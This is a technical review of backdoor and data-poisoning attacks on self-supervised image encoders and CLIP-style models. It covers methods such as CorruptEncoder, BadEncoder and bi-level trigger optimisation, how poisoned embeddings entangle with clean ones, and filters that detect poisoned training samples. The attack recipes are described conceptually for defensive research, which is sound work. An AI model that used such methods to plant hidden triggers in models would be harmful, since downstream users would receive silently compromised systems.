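Liu and colleagues turned PoisonedEncoder into a backdoor by joining photographs of the target class to various other pictures carrying the trigger. With a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger worked on 97% of STL10 test pictures, averaged over ten runs. They tested only one target class, "airplane".

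CorruptEncoder, from Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (2022), uses the same idea but needs only three pictures of the target class, whereas SSL-Backdoor and CTRL use several hundred. The attacker cuts out an object of the target class and places it, along with the trigger, on an unrelated background. If the attack reused whole photographs, the encoder could associate the trigger with their repeated backgrounds instead of with the object.

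Zhang and colleagues calculated how likely cropping is to separate the two things. For a crop of size s, let p₁(s) be the chance that the crop lies entirely inside the object and misses the trigger. Let p₂(s) be the chance that it contains the whole trigger and misses the object. If the crop size is equally likely to take any value up to S, the chance of a useful pair is

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

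This probability depends on how the attacker arranges the picture. In experiments, the attack success rate was highest near the arrangement calculated to be best.

For encoders trained with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the attack success rate was 96% for a classifier of the same 100 classes, 90% for 100 other ImageNet classes, 89% for flowers and 72% for pet breeds. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an unpoisoned encoder's.

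Removing individual alterations from training gives direct evidence that cropping is responsible. The success rate on the 100 other classes fell from 90% to 69% when Zhang and colleagues turned off every alteration except cropping, and to 2% when they turned off only cropping. Turning off cropping also reduced clean accuracy from 61% to 31%, so it is not a practical defence. Liu and colleagues saw the same trade-off with PoisonedEncoder. Without cropping, the attack succeeded in one trial out of ten instead of eight, and clean accuracy on STL10 fell from 72% to 39%.

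Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the two crops close together, so that the encoder rarely received the object in one crop and the trigger in the other. This reduced the attack success rate to 0.9%, with a clean accuracy of 56%.

These results seem to conflict with the finding of Saha and colleagues that a patch in only one copy hardly works. The likely explanation is that both copies in their test showed the same target-class picture, so the encoder could match them by their ordinary content and learn to ignore the patch. In a useful pair from CorruptEncoder, one crop shows only part of the object and the other shows the trigger on a piece of background. The crops share no content, so the encoder can lower the loss only by giving the object and the trigger similar embeddings.

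### Optimising the trigger

The attacks above use hand-designed triggers, which are vulnerable to augmentation. Sun and colleagues argue that contrastive learning can also weaken the association between such a trigger and the target class. Its pressure towards uniformity spreads the embeddings of different pictures apart, including those of poisoned pictures that share a trigger.

Their method, bi-level trigger optimisation, searches for a trigger that withstands both pressures. The attacker alternates between training a substitute encoder on poisoned data, to simulate the victim's training, and adjusting a second network that adds a faint trigger to pictures. The adjustments aim to keep triggered pictures close to the target class in the substitute's embeddings. The trigger differs from picture to picture. The attacker does not need to know the victim's method, encoder or data, but needs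 target-class pictures and enough computing power for the simulation.

With a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack success rate was 85% to 95% on CIFAR-10 and 96% to 99.8% on ImageNet-100. The trigger also worked with training methods other than the simulated one, and with eight encoder architectures, at success rates between 87% and 93% on CIFAR-10. Adding blur, which had nearly eliminated the CTRL attack, had no effect on this one.

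The evidence that uniformity limits the older attacks is less clear. Sun and colleagues found that poisoned images spread out less during SimCLR training under their attack than under SSL-Backdoor or CTRL, as they had predicted. If repulsion between images were the main obstacle, we might expect hand-made triggers to work much better on methods without negatives. When they re-ran CTRL on CIFAR-10, its success rate was 32% with SimCLR, which uses negatives, and 24% and 35% with BYOL and SimSiam, which don't. But on CIFAR-100, BYOL was much more vulnerable than SimCLR, at 86% against 53%. BYOL and SimSiam also spread embeddings apart by other means, so these comparisons don't show whether repulsion is the main obstacle.

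### Changing the encoder directly

An attacker who can alter the encoder can implant the trigger directly instead of relying on the training process to pick it up. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) considers two such attackers: a dishonest company that trains and distributes encoders, and an outsider who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. The victim then uses the altered encoder to train a classifier on clean data.

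The first of BadEncoder's two aims is effectiveness, meaning that classifiers built on the encoder should assign triggered images to the attacker's target class. The attacker adjusts the encoder's weights so that triggered images get embeddings similar to those of a few reference images of the target class. The reference images must also keep roughly the embeddings that the clean encoder gave them. Otherwise the encoder could bring the two groups together far from the rest of the target class, and the classifier would not assign either group to that class.

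The attacker's other aim is utility, which means keeping the encoder as useful as before on clean pictures. To do this, the attacker keeps the embeddings of a set of clean pictures close to their original values. These pictures don't need labels and don't have to come from the encoder's original training data. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the losses for the two aims.

In one experiment, Jia and colleagues altered an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, and the victim used it to classify traffic signs. The attack success rate was 99%. In most experiments, clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The attack also worked on an encoder that Google trained on ImageNet and on the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, so an attacker can start from a large public model instead of training one.

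Tao, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a distribution-preserving attack of the same kind, which aims to give the embeddings of triggered pictures the same distribution as those of clean pictures. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) describe this attack as an extension of BadEncoder that makes triggered pictures harder to distinguish from clean ones.

### What each attacker needs, and which results held up

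The table compares the backdoors by what the attacker needs and how often each one worked in the original experiments. The percentages come from different datasets and encoders, so they don't give a strict ranking.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | Several hundred target-class pictures | 0.5% | About 9% (MoCo v2) and 29% (BYOL) on ImageNet-100 |
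| CTRL | Several hundred target-class pictures | 1% | 62–85% on CIFAR-10, 20–39% on ImageNet-100 |
| PoisonedEncoder with a trigger | 50 target-class pictures and 500 others | 1% | 97% on STL10 |
| CorruptEncoder | 3 target-class pictures and unrelated backgrounds | 0.5% | 72–96% on four tasks |
| Bi-level trigger optimisation | Target-class pictures and a simulated training run | 1% | 85–95% on CIFAR-10, 96–99.8% on ImageNet-100 |
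| BadEncoder | A trained encoder, unlabelled pictures, at least one target-class picture, and a victim who uses the altered encoder | None | 99% on traffic signs |

BadEncoder requires the most access. As Jia and colleagues point out, it works only if the victim takes an encoder from an untrusted source. The other attacks only require getting pictures into the training data, but they poison 0.5% or 1% of it, which is 50 to 100 times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor using captions. These rates may overstate the difficulty if, as with captions, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred pictures might suffice in a much larger dataset, but their evidence is limited. When they attacked a single class on the full ImageNet, they poisoned about 1,300 pictures, or 0.1%, and the classifier assigned about 2% of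 patched pictures to the target class.

Later papers repeated some of these attacks, usually to compare them with a new one. They confirmed that SSL-Backdoor is weak. On ImageNet-100, Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of 5.5%, and Sun and colleagues measured 6% to 14% with twice the original poisoning rate. But some papers understate the original results. Zhang and colleagues say the original success rates were below 10%, which is true of MoCo v2 but not of BYOL. Li and colleagues cite a success rate of at most 2% on ImageNet-100, but that figure fits the single-class attack on the full ImageNet.

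CTRL can clearly plant a backdoor, but its success rate varies much more between experiments, so no single figure describes it well. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and a poisoning rate of 1%, the original paper reported a success rate of 85%. Li and colleagues used a trigger of the same kind in their 2023 comparison of supervised and contrastive backdoors and measured 98%. A year later, Sun and colleagues measured 32%. Unfamiliarity with the attack is unlikely to explain the gap, because Ting Wang co-wrote all three papers. The training runs did differ, as the encoders in the last experiment had a clean accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% in the other two. On ImageNet-100, the re-runs had higher success rates than the original, at 42% and 47% against 20%.

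The re-runs of PoisonedEncoder tested it in different ways and got different results. The CTRL paper used the version that targets particular chosen pictures, but measured whether it worked on any picture with a trigger, which it was not designed to do. It succeeded 11% of the time on CIFAR-10, no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues tested it as a backdoor, with the same trigger and reference pictures as CorruptEncoder, and it succeeded 44% to 77% of the time on four tasks. Their result supports the principle of pairing through crops, though the attack was less reliable than on STL10.

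Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used small encoders and at most about 1.3 million pictures. Researchers still use the attacks to test defences. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) includes CTRL and BadEncoder in its tests. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) test patches, optimised triggers and patterns like CTRL's on several kinds of encoder.

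## What do poisoned samples do to the learned embeddings?

In image-only contrastive learning, poisoned samples usually end up among clean samples of the target class in the embedding space, which researchers call entanglement. In supervised training, they usually form a separate cluster, even though the model assigns them to the target class. Many detectors look for such a cluster, so entanglement makes poisoned samples harder to find.

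Most of the evidence comes from a 2023 study by Li and colleagues that compared supervised and contrastive backdoors. They measured how quickly each kind of model learns the poison and where the poisoned embeddings end up, then tested an explanation for the difference.

### The same poison with and without labels

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 with a poisoning rate of 1%. They used SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo for the contrastive runs. In most of the contrastive and supervised runs, the trigger appeared only on pictures of the target class, and the supervised models got those pictures with their correct labels. The main trigger was the faint repeating pattern from CTRL.

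The supervised models trained for 20 passes through the data and the contrastive models for 500, because supervised models learn faster. All of them reached between 81% and 86% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. This makes the models comparable, but longer training might have changed the supervised results.

In the runs with 100 classes, 1% of the training set equals the size of one class, if the classes are equally large. Taken at face value, the settings mean that every training picture of the target class carried the trigger, compared with one in ten on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore a better guide to attacks that poison only part of a class.

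### How quickly the model learns the poison

In supervised training, the loss on poisoned samples fell well before the loss on clean ones. In some runs, it dropped almost to zero within a few passes through the training data. The gap was widest on CIFAR-100, where the classes are hard to tell apart but the trigger is still easy to spot.

In contrastive training, the losses on poisoned and clean samples fell gradually and at a similar pace with all three methods. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the loss on poisoned samples was slightly lower, but it did not drop early.

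Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each model has to learn from a poisoned picture. A supervised model can get the label right by detecting the trigger alone. They argue that a contrastive encoder also learns the picture's content, which takes longer.

The two losses also have different ranges. With SimCLR's usual loss and the batch size and temperature in this study, an encoder that gives all pictures equally similar embeddings has a loss of about 6.9. The loss is still about 4.9 if the two views of each picture have identical embeddings and the embeddings of different pictures are at right angles. Poisoned samples therefore can't be identified by a loss near zero, as they can in supervised training.

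The early drop in loss on poisoned pictures returns when training uses labels. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored encoder on a small labelled set that included 50 poisoned pictures, the loss on those pictures fell much faster than on clean ones. However, this encoder had already learned the trigger, which would have made the poisoned pictures easy to fit.

### Where the poisoned samples end up

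Li and colleagues plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, a method that maps high-dimensional points onto a plane while trying to keep neighbours together. On CIFAR-10, the supervised model's poisoned samples formed a cluster well away from the clean target-class samples. With contrastive learning, the two groups largely overlapped.

*Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense* (2022) independently supports the supervised half of this result. In all five CIFAR-10 attacks it describes, two of them clean-label, the poisoned samples formed a new cluster of their own.

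Because t-SNE distorts distances, Li and colleagues also defined an entanglement ratio. They treat the poisoned samples as an extra class and draw equally many samples from every class to form a pool. They then take m further clean pictures of the target class, x₁ to x_m, and find the k nearest neighbours of each one in the pool. The ratio for class c is the average share of neighbours that belong to it:

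$$\mathrm{ER}(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{n_c(x_i)}{k}$$

where n_c(x_i) is the number of neighbours of x_i in class c. If poisoned and clean target-class samples are thoroughly mixed, the two groups have about the same ratio.

With MoCo on CIFAR-100, both ratios were about 31%. If the neighbours were random, each of the 101 groups would get about 1%. In the supervised models, the ratio for poisoned samples was similar to the ratio for any unrelated class.

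The 31% figure needs a baseline, though. If the poisoned samples in the pool came from the training set, they were pictures of the target class with a faint pattern added, so an encoder that had never learned the trigger might also place them near the rest of their class. The supervised comparison does show that labels can lead a model to separate these pictures from the rest of their class, despite the shared content.

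The CTRL paper by Li and colleagues uses a version of the ratio that avoids this problem. It adds the trigger to test pictures from all classes and measures what share of their nearest clean neighbours belong to the target class. At the best trigger strength, the share was about 100%. The pictures' content cannot explain this result, so the trigger must have moved pictures from other classes into the target class's region.

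Even when the embeddings of triggered and clean pictures overlap, the triggered ones are packed more tightly. In a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that the average distance between two triggered pictures was much smaller than between two clean pictures of any one class. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) also describes this concentration, and identifies it as what makes detection possible without class information.

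The embeddings of triggered pictures also keep some of the target class's meaning when the encoder is reused for a new task. In one CTRL experiment, the target class was "truck", which the new task did not include. Li and colleagues found that the new classifier tended to mistake triggered pictures for buses, pickup trucks and trains.

### Does the overlap run through the whole network?

To find out where in the network the overlap arises, Li and colleagues truncated a backdoored SimCLR encoder at different depths and trained a classifier on the output at each one. They found a similar pattern of entanglement ratios at every depth and concluded that the encoder processes the trigger and the image's content together throughout.

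| Where the encoder was cut | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second group of layers | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Third group | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Fourth group, first block | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Fourth group, second block | 83.1% | 86.4% |

The success rates suggest a less even process. At the earliest cut, the classifier labeled most clean images correctly, but the trigger worked only slightly more often than the 10% expected by chance. Most of the backdoor's effect appeared in later layers. This also suggests that a high entanglement ratio in an early layer is not enough to create a working backdoor.

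In CLIP-style models, some triggers also seem to act mainly on late layers. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits image embeddings into the contributions of the network's components. Small patches mainly affected attention heads, which combine information from different parts of a picture, and the affected heads were concentrated in the last layer. Triggers spread over the whole picture mainly affected the multi-layer perceptrons, which process each part of the picture separately.

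*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compares two CLIP-based classifiers, one fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other on poisoned ones. Adding the trigger to an image substantially changed the concepts that the poisoned model's attention heads responded to, but had little effect on those in the clean model.

### Why a stronger trigger can fail

Li and colleagues propose that a contrastive backdoor needs two links to connect the trigger to the target class. The content of the poisoned images links them to clean images of the target class, and the trigger links them to one another. In supervised training, the label connects the trigger to the target class directly, so the link through content is unnecessary.

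This would explain why CTRL's success rate rose and then fell as the trigger got stronger. In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues found the same pattern with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo, and the entanglement ratio followed a similar curve. Supervised attacks again showed no fall.

They also estimated how much of a picture's content remains in its embedding when the trigger is added. They used the mutual information between the embeddings of the same picture with and without the trigger, which measures how much one embedding reveals about the other. If the trigger replaces the content, the embedding with the trigger reveals little about the clean one.

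In the supervised models, mutual information dropped quickly to its minimum as the attack's success rate approached 100%. In the contrastive models, it declined gradually, and the attack worked best while some mutual information remained. Both kinds of attack can reach a 100% success rate, so the success rate alone would not show this difference. The mutual information estimate used only 2,000 images and does not distinguish an object from its background, so it is a rough measure of how much relevant content survives.

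With patch triggers, the success rate also rose and then fell as the patch grew. With MoCo, it was 10% for a single-pixel patch, 64% for a patch 10 pixels wide and below 1% for one 20 pixels wide. The last figure is well below chance, so the large patch still had a strong effect. It apparently moved pictures together to somewhere outside the target class, as the explanation predicts. Individual values are noisy, though, and the paper gives both 33% and 57% for what appears to be the same patch with SimCLR.

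In one CTRL test, Li and colleagues strengthened the trigger only at test time. As they raised it to five times its training strength, the success rate rose from 36% to 99%, with no later drop. This suggests that the fall in success rate occurs because a strong trigger during training prevents the encoder from linking it to the class, although this test covered a narrower range of strengths.

### What the theory proves

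The CTRL paper also contains a theorem about this rise and fall. It uses the simplified model from the previous section, in which a triggered picture's embedding is a mixture of content and trigger, and the trigger's share is α. Suppose that training has raised the similarity between two copies of a poisoned picture to at least 1 − ε, and that augmentation leaves the trigger unchanged. The content and the trigger can contribute at most (1 − α)² and α² to this similarity by themselves. The rest has to come from the similarity between the trigger r and the target-class picture x, so

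$$f(x)\cdot f(r)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

Now add the trigger to a picture y from another class. If embeddings spread evenly over the sphere, y and x are at right angles on average, and only the trigger's share brings the triggered picture closer to x:

$$\operatorname{mean}\, f(y\oplus r)\cdot f(x)\ \ge\ \alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.40 when α is 0.5, 0.55 when α is 0.8 and −0.05 when α is 0.95. Li and colleagues use this to explain why the overlap first grows and then shrinks. But the theorem gives only a lower bound, so the similarity itself need not fall when the bound does.

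A more basic weakness is that the model doesn't rescale the mixture of trigger and content vectors to length one. A mixture of two vectors of length one is shorter than one unless they point the same way, so by requiring a similarity close to 1, the theorem assumes its conclusion that trigger and content point the same way. Real training uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so two copies of a poisoned picture could match perfectly even if the trigger and content were at right angles. The case for entanglement therefore depends on the measurements rather than on this proof.

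### Captions produce a different pattern

CLIP-style models also use a contrastive loss, but their poisoned images behave more like those in supervised training. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) backdoored such a model with "banana" as the target and compared the embeddings of 500 images with and without the trigger. The average cosine similarity between the two versions of an image was about 0.19, compared with 0.8 in a clean model. The triggered images clustered together, away from the clean ones.

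They were not close to the clean banana images either, with a similarity of only about 0.25. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (2024) likewise describes triggered images in backdoored CLIP models as clustering around the trigger regardless of what they show.

The models learned the poisoned pairs early. Bansal and colleagues found that image-caption similarity rose much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that the gap between the two groups was widest in the first pass through the data. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes a method for setting suspicious pairs aside early on. With this method, one extra pass with the CLIP loss at a low learning rate let 6.8% more poisoned pairs into the set treated as safe.

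Li and colleagues' explanation can account for this difference. In the usual attack on a CLIP-style model, the poisoned images show random things, so they share no content with real pictures of the target. The false caption connects the trigger to the target, much as a label does, and the encoder can ignore the rest of the image. Entanglement therefore seems to depend on what the attacker pairs together, not just on the contrastive loss. A clean-label attack on a CLIP-style model would test this, because its poisoned images do show the target.

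### How far the results carry

Li and colleagues repeated their SimCLR measurements on CIFAR-10 with three other encoders, ResNet-50, ShuffleNet and MobileNet, and found the same patterns, so the patterns are probably not peculiar to ResNet-18. But all four encoders are convolutional networks, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. Li and colleagues leave open whether the findings hold for text, for models trained on several kinds of data, or for methods such as masked autoencoders.

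Image-only poisoning also works on newer training methods. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) reports success rates of up to 55% with DINO and 70% with MoCo v3 on ImageNet-100. These figures don't establish that the embeddings of poisoned and clean samples overlap, since supervised backdoors can succeed without any overlap.

Some later evidence suggests the pattern depends on the attack. *IPBA* (2025), a study of federated self-supervised learning, includes t-SNE maps for BadEncoder and for WaNet, whose trigger slightly warps the picture. For both attacks, the triggered pictures lie far from the clean ones. BadEncoder's attacker changes the encoder directly, so the attack can work without the two links that Li and colleagues describe.

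Work from 2026 mostly builds on the idea of entanglement without measuring it again. For example, the review by Kuniyilh and Machacy cites entanglement as the reason supervised defences often fail. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen and colleagues assume that a backdoored encoder places triggered pictures in the target class's cluster, and ask whether other encoders would place them elsewhere.

Their theory builds on the observation that large encoders tend to agree on which pictures are similar, even when trained independently. They define a score for how badly one encoder's embedding fits those from trusted encoders. They prove that the ideal score is higher on average when the embeddings come from different pictures than when they come from the same picture. The gap is at least as large as the mutual information between the encoder and the trusted ones.

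This result does not transfer directly to the poisoned samples that Li and colleagues studied. The proof compares embeddings of unrelated pictures, but a successful contrastive backdoor seems to leave some of the original picture's content in the embedding. A triggered picture may therefore fit the trusted encoders better than an unrelated picture would, which would make the gap smaller than the theorem implies.

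## Can poisoned samples be found in the training data?

Filters have found nearly all the poisoned samples in many experiments, but every filter misses some attacks. A filter scores each training sample by how suspicious it looks and removes the highest-scoring samples before the model trains on the rest.

The defender usually doesn't know the trigger, the target or the poisoning rate, or even whether the data is poisoned. Contrastive learning makes detection harder still, because many older filters examine one class at a time and so need labels.

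Low poisoning rates make false alarms a problem. At a rate of 0.01%, a dataset of 2.3 million image-caption pairs contains about 230 poisoned ones. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of the clean pairs removes about 23,000 of them. Even if it also removes every poisoned pair, only about 1% of the pairs it removes are poisoned.

Removing most of the poisoned samples may not prevent a backdoor. If an attacker plants 300 images and a filter catches three-quarters of them, 75 remain. Carlini and Terzis found that 75 could be enough to create a strong backdoor in a model trained on up to a million pairs.

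### Filters from supervised learning

In supervised training, the loss on poisoned samples falls unusually fast. Anti-backdoor learning therefore flags the samples with the lowest loss early in training. Li and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%, using the faint repeating pattern from CTRL as the trigger.

| Share of training data flagged | Poison caught, supervised training | Poison caught, contrastive training |
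|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

The contrastive results are poor but better than chance. This filter caught 39.6% of the poisoned pictures, while flagging 5% of the data at random would catch about 5% of them. The poisoned pictures tended to have a fairly low loss, but many clean pictures had a lower one.

On CLIP-style models, the same filter performed close to chance or worse. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, Huang and colleagues measured an AUC of 28% for a patch trigger and between 47% and 64% for other attacks. They suggest that the loss is too noisy to use because it depends on which other pairs are in the batch. Noise can't explain the 28%, though, because it would push the AUC towards 50%. An AUC of 28% means that the poisoned pairs usually had a higher loss than the clean ones.

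Activation clustering uses the outputs of a network's next-to-last layer to split each class into two clusters. It then finds the class that two clusters fit best and treats that class's smaller cluster as poison. Li and colleagues supplied the labels the method needs, but on a SimCLR encoder it still failed to identify the target class, which scored lower than some clean classes.

The statistical contamination analyser, SCAn, divides each picture's embedding into a part shared by the whole class and a part specific to that picture. It then looks for a class that seems to contain two groups. When Li and colleagues allowed it to flag 0.5% of clean pictures, it detected 63% of the poisoned pictures in supervised training and 28% in contrastive training.

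Both methods expect poisoned samples to stand apart from the rest of their class, so entanglement makes them less effective. Detection also depends on the trigger. When the trigger was a patch instead of the repeating pattern, SCAn caught 85.5% of the poisoned samples in supervised training and 76.7% in contrastive training, with 2% of clean pictures flagged.

Cognitive Distillation, another method from supervised learning, worked better on CLIP-style models. It searches each picture for the smallest part that is enough to produce roughly the same model output, and uses the size of that part as the score. In Huang and colleagues' tests with a ResNet-50, its AUC was above 95% for every attack except clean-label poisoning, where it was 49%. With a ViT-B/16 image encoder, the AUC ranged from 8% to 96%. The method is also slow, taking 11.2 hours on a dataset that the next method processed in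 about 15 minutes.

### Looking for local outliers

Huang and colleagues used general methods for finding outliers, most of them not designed for backdoors. They reasoned that the trigger moves poisoned images into a region of the embedding space far from clean images, so a poisoned image should have no close neighbours in a small random sample of the data.

The simplest score is the k-distance, the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large k-distance means that the point's surroundings are sparse. But some parts of the space are sparse for clean images too, so a better test may be whether a point's surroundings are sparser than its neighbours' surroundings. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) measures this:

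$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here q is the point being scored, N_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours, and d_k is the k-distance. Suppose k is 3, the point has a k-distance of 0.6, and its neighbours have k-distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing 0.6 by each of these gives 3, 2 and 1.5, and the score is their average, about 2.2. A point scores about 1 when its k-distance is similar to those of its neighbours.

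Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) adds an exponent to each ratio:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{m(o)}$$

The exponent m(o) is the local intrinsic dimensionality near the neighbour o, which measures how quickly the number of points grows with distance. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many, so the dimensionality is 2. In a solid volume, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many, so the dimensionality is 3. The same ratio of distances therefore implies a larger difference in density where the dimensionality is higher. With an exponent of 2 for all three neighbours, the example's score rises from 2.2 to 5.1. SLOF is the special case in which every exponent is 1.

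To apply these scores, Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP-style model on the untrusted data as usual. They then compare each image's embedding with the image and caption embeddings in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, with k set to 16. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average, so a poisoned image's neighbours are almost always clean.

Scoring 2.3 million pairs from Conceptual Captions took about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Training the model beforehand took about 100 GPU hours. The table gives the AUC for each attack and the attack's success rate.

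| Attack | Attack success, ResNet-50 | SLOF AUC, ResNet-50 | Attack success, ViT-B/16 | SLOF AUC, ViT-B/16 | k-distance AUC, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Patch, clean-label | 95.0% | 97.1% | 19.0% | 71.5% | 69.2% |
| Colour filter | 78.7% | 99.6% | 41.4% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Slight warping | 83.8% | 99.9% | 12.2% | 96.6% | 98.5% |
| Blended-in picture | 75.9% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 88.4% | 99.7% |
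| Periodic pattern | 67.3% | 99.7% | 82.9% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Bi-level trigger optimisation | 98.3% | 99.9% | 13.2% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 99.7% | 28.5% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 98.7% | 36.2% | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 95.7% |

On ResNet-50, SLOF had an AUC above 99% for eight of the ten attacks. DAO, which corrects for dimensionality, had almost identical results. On ViT-B/16, the k-distance did much better than SLOF on the blended-in picture but worse when there were several targets, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose between them in advance. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to filter the data and then training any model on what is left.

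Clean-label poisoning was the hardest attack to detect with either encoder. Clean-label images really do show the target, so their embeddings may lie closer to those of clean target images. This explanation is more likely than the encoder having learned too little about the trigger for the poison to be detectable. On ViT-B/16, clean-label poisoning succeeded only 19% of the time, but the warping attack succeeded even less often, 12% of the time, and SLOF still detected it with an AUC of 97%.

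A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. To catch 95% of the patch poison on ResNet-50, SLOF had to flag 0.25% of the clean images, or nearly 6,000 of them for about 220 poisoned ones. For clean-label poison, it had to flag 11%. On ViT-B/16, it had to flag 23% for the patch and 63% for the blended-in picture. The k-distance had to flag less than 0.1% for the blended-in picture.

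The method also worked on two other web datasets, though its results were weaker for clean-label poisoning. With a ResNet-50, SLOF's AUC for that attack was about 90% on Conceptual 12M and 89% on RedCaps.

Higher poisoning rates did little harm to detection until they became unrealistic. For the patch trigger, SLOF's AUC stayed above 99.8% up to a rate of 5%, then fell to 63% at 10%. Raising k from 16 to 256 restored it to nearly 100%. At 5%, a batch contains about 100 poisoned images, so a poisoned image's 16 nearest neighbours could all be poisoned. Detection still worked at that rate, so the scarcity of poisoned images in each batch can't fully explain why it works.

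Huang and colleagues then removed the 10% of images with the highest DAO scores and trained a new ResNet-50 model from scratch. The attack success rate fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks they tested this way. It was still 9.6% for the colour filter and 15% for three triggers with several targets. Adding a second training objective, which brings the embeddings of similar images together, reduced the rate to at most 0.3% for every attack.

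They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and controls the training process. The attacker tried to lower the outlier scores, but this did not make detection worse. They tested only one strategy and one trigger, so this is limited evidence that the method would resist other informed attackers.

### An accidental backdoor

Huang and colleagues also ranked the images in the unpoisoned Conceptual Captions dataset by DAO outlier score and inspected the top-ranked ones by hand. There they found the repeated birthday-cake pictures, which seem to have created a backdoor without any attacker.

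To find the cake trigger, they searched for a pattern that would bring any image's embedding close to that of the cake's caption. As a control, they repeated the search with a great white shark as the target. Two attempts gave patterns that worked 45% and 13% of the time, compared with 92% for the cake.

The control supports the claim that the cake is a real backdoor, but the comparison is not quite fair. The cake search started from one of the cake pictures and used an exact caption from the training data, while the shark searches started from random values and used a generic caption. Either difference could account for some of the gap.

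### Comparing images with their captions

Many attacks on CLIP-style models attach false captions to images, so a filter can look for pairs that don't match. But a model trained on the poisoned pairs soon learns to match each image to its false caption. SafeCLIP, the method in *Better Safe than Sorry*, compares images and captions before this happens.

SafeCLIP first trains the image and text encoders separately for five passes through the data. This moves the representations of cat pictures closer together, and likewise those of captions about aeroplanes, without matching any image to its caption. SafeCLIP then trains for one pass with the ordinary CLIP loss at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This roughly lines up the image and caption clusters, but a cat picture with an aeroplane caption should still have a low similarity.

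SafeCLIP then fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities of all the pairs. A pair goes into the "safe" set if it has at least a 90% probability of belonging to the curve with the higher average. In a test on a million pairs, the poisoning rate was 0.05% in the full dataset and 0.000375% in the safe set. Taken at face value, the lower rate means the safe set had less than one poisoned pair on average, but it contained only 11% of the data.

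Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% put 45% of the data in the safe set and made the poisoning rate there 17 times as high. SafeCLIP instead keeps the 90% threshold and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data after each pass. It still trains on the remaining images and captions, but separately.

In the original experiments on Conceptual Captions, SafeCLIP reduced the success rates of five attacks from 58–100% to at most 0.3%. Huang and colleagues got much worse results on the same dataset. SafeCLIP stopped their patch attack completely, but the blended-in picture still succeeded 54% of the time, the colour filter 55% and clean-label poison 20%. SafeCLIP's detection step had an AUC of 83% for the patch, 57% for the blended-in picture and 47% for clean-label poison.

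The captions may explain part of the difference. Huang and colleagues wrote their false captions from a template, while *Better Safe than Sorry* used more varied ones from the training data. Nearly identical captions might be easier to learn during the single pass with the CLIP loss.

Clean-label poison is hard to filter out because its captions correctly describe the images. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports a test in which SafeCLIP kept 94.5% of such images out of its safe set. It also kept out about 89% of all the data, so the filter barely distinguished the poisoned images from clean ones. The attack still failed, perhaps because SafeCLIP's training weakens triggers in other ways.

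The comparison can also use a clean public model, which was not trained on the poison. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested several filters of this kind against 19 attacks on CLIP-style models, vision-language models that answer questions, and image encoders. Removing the pairs with the lowest image-caption similarity caught 97% of the poison in a patch backdoor and all of it in targeted poisoning, but almost none when the attacker used plausible pairs. On average, it caught 37%.

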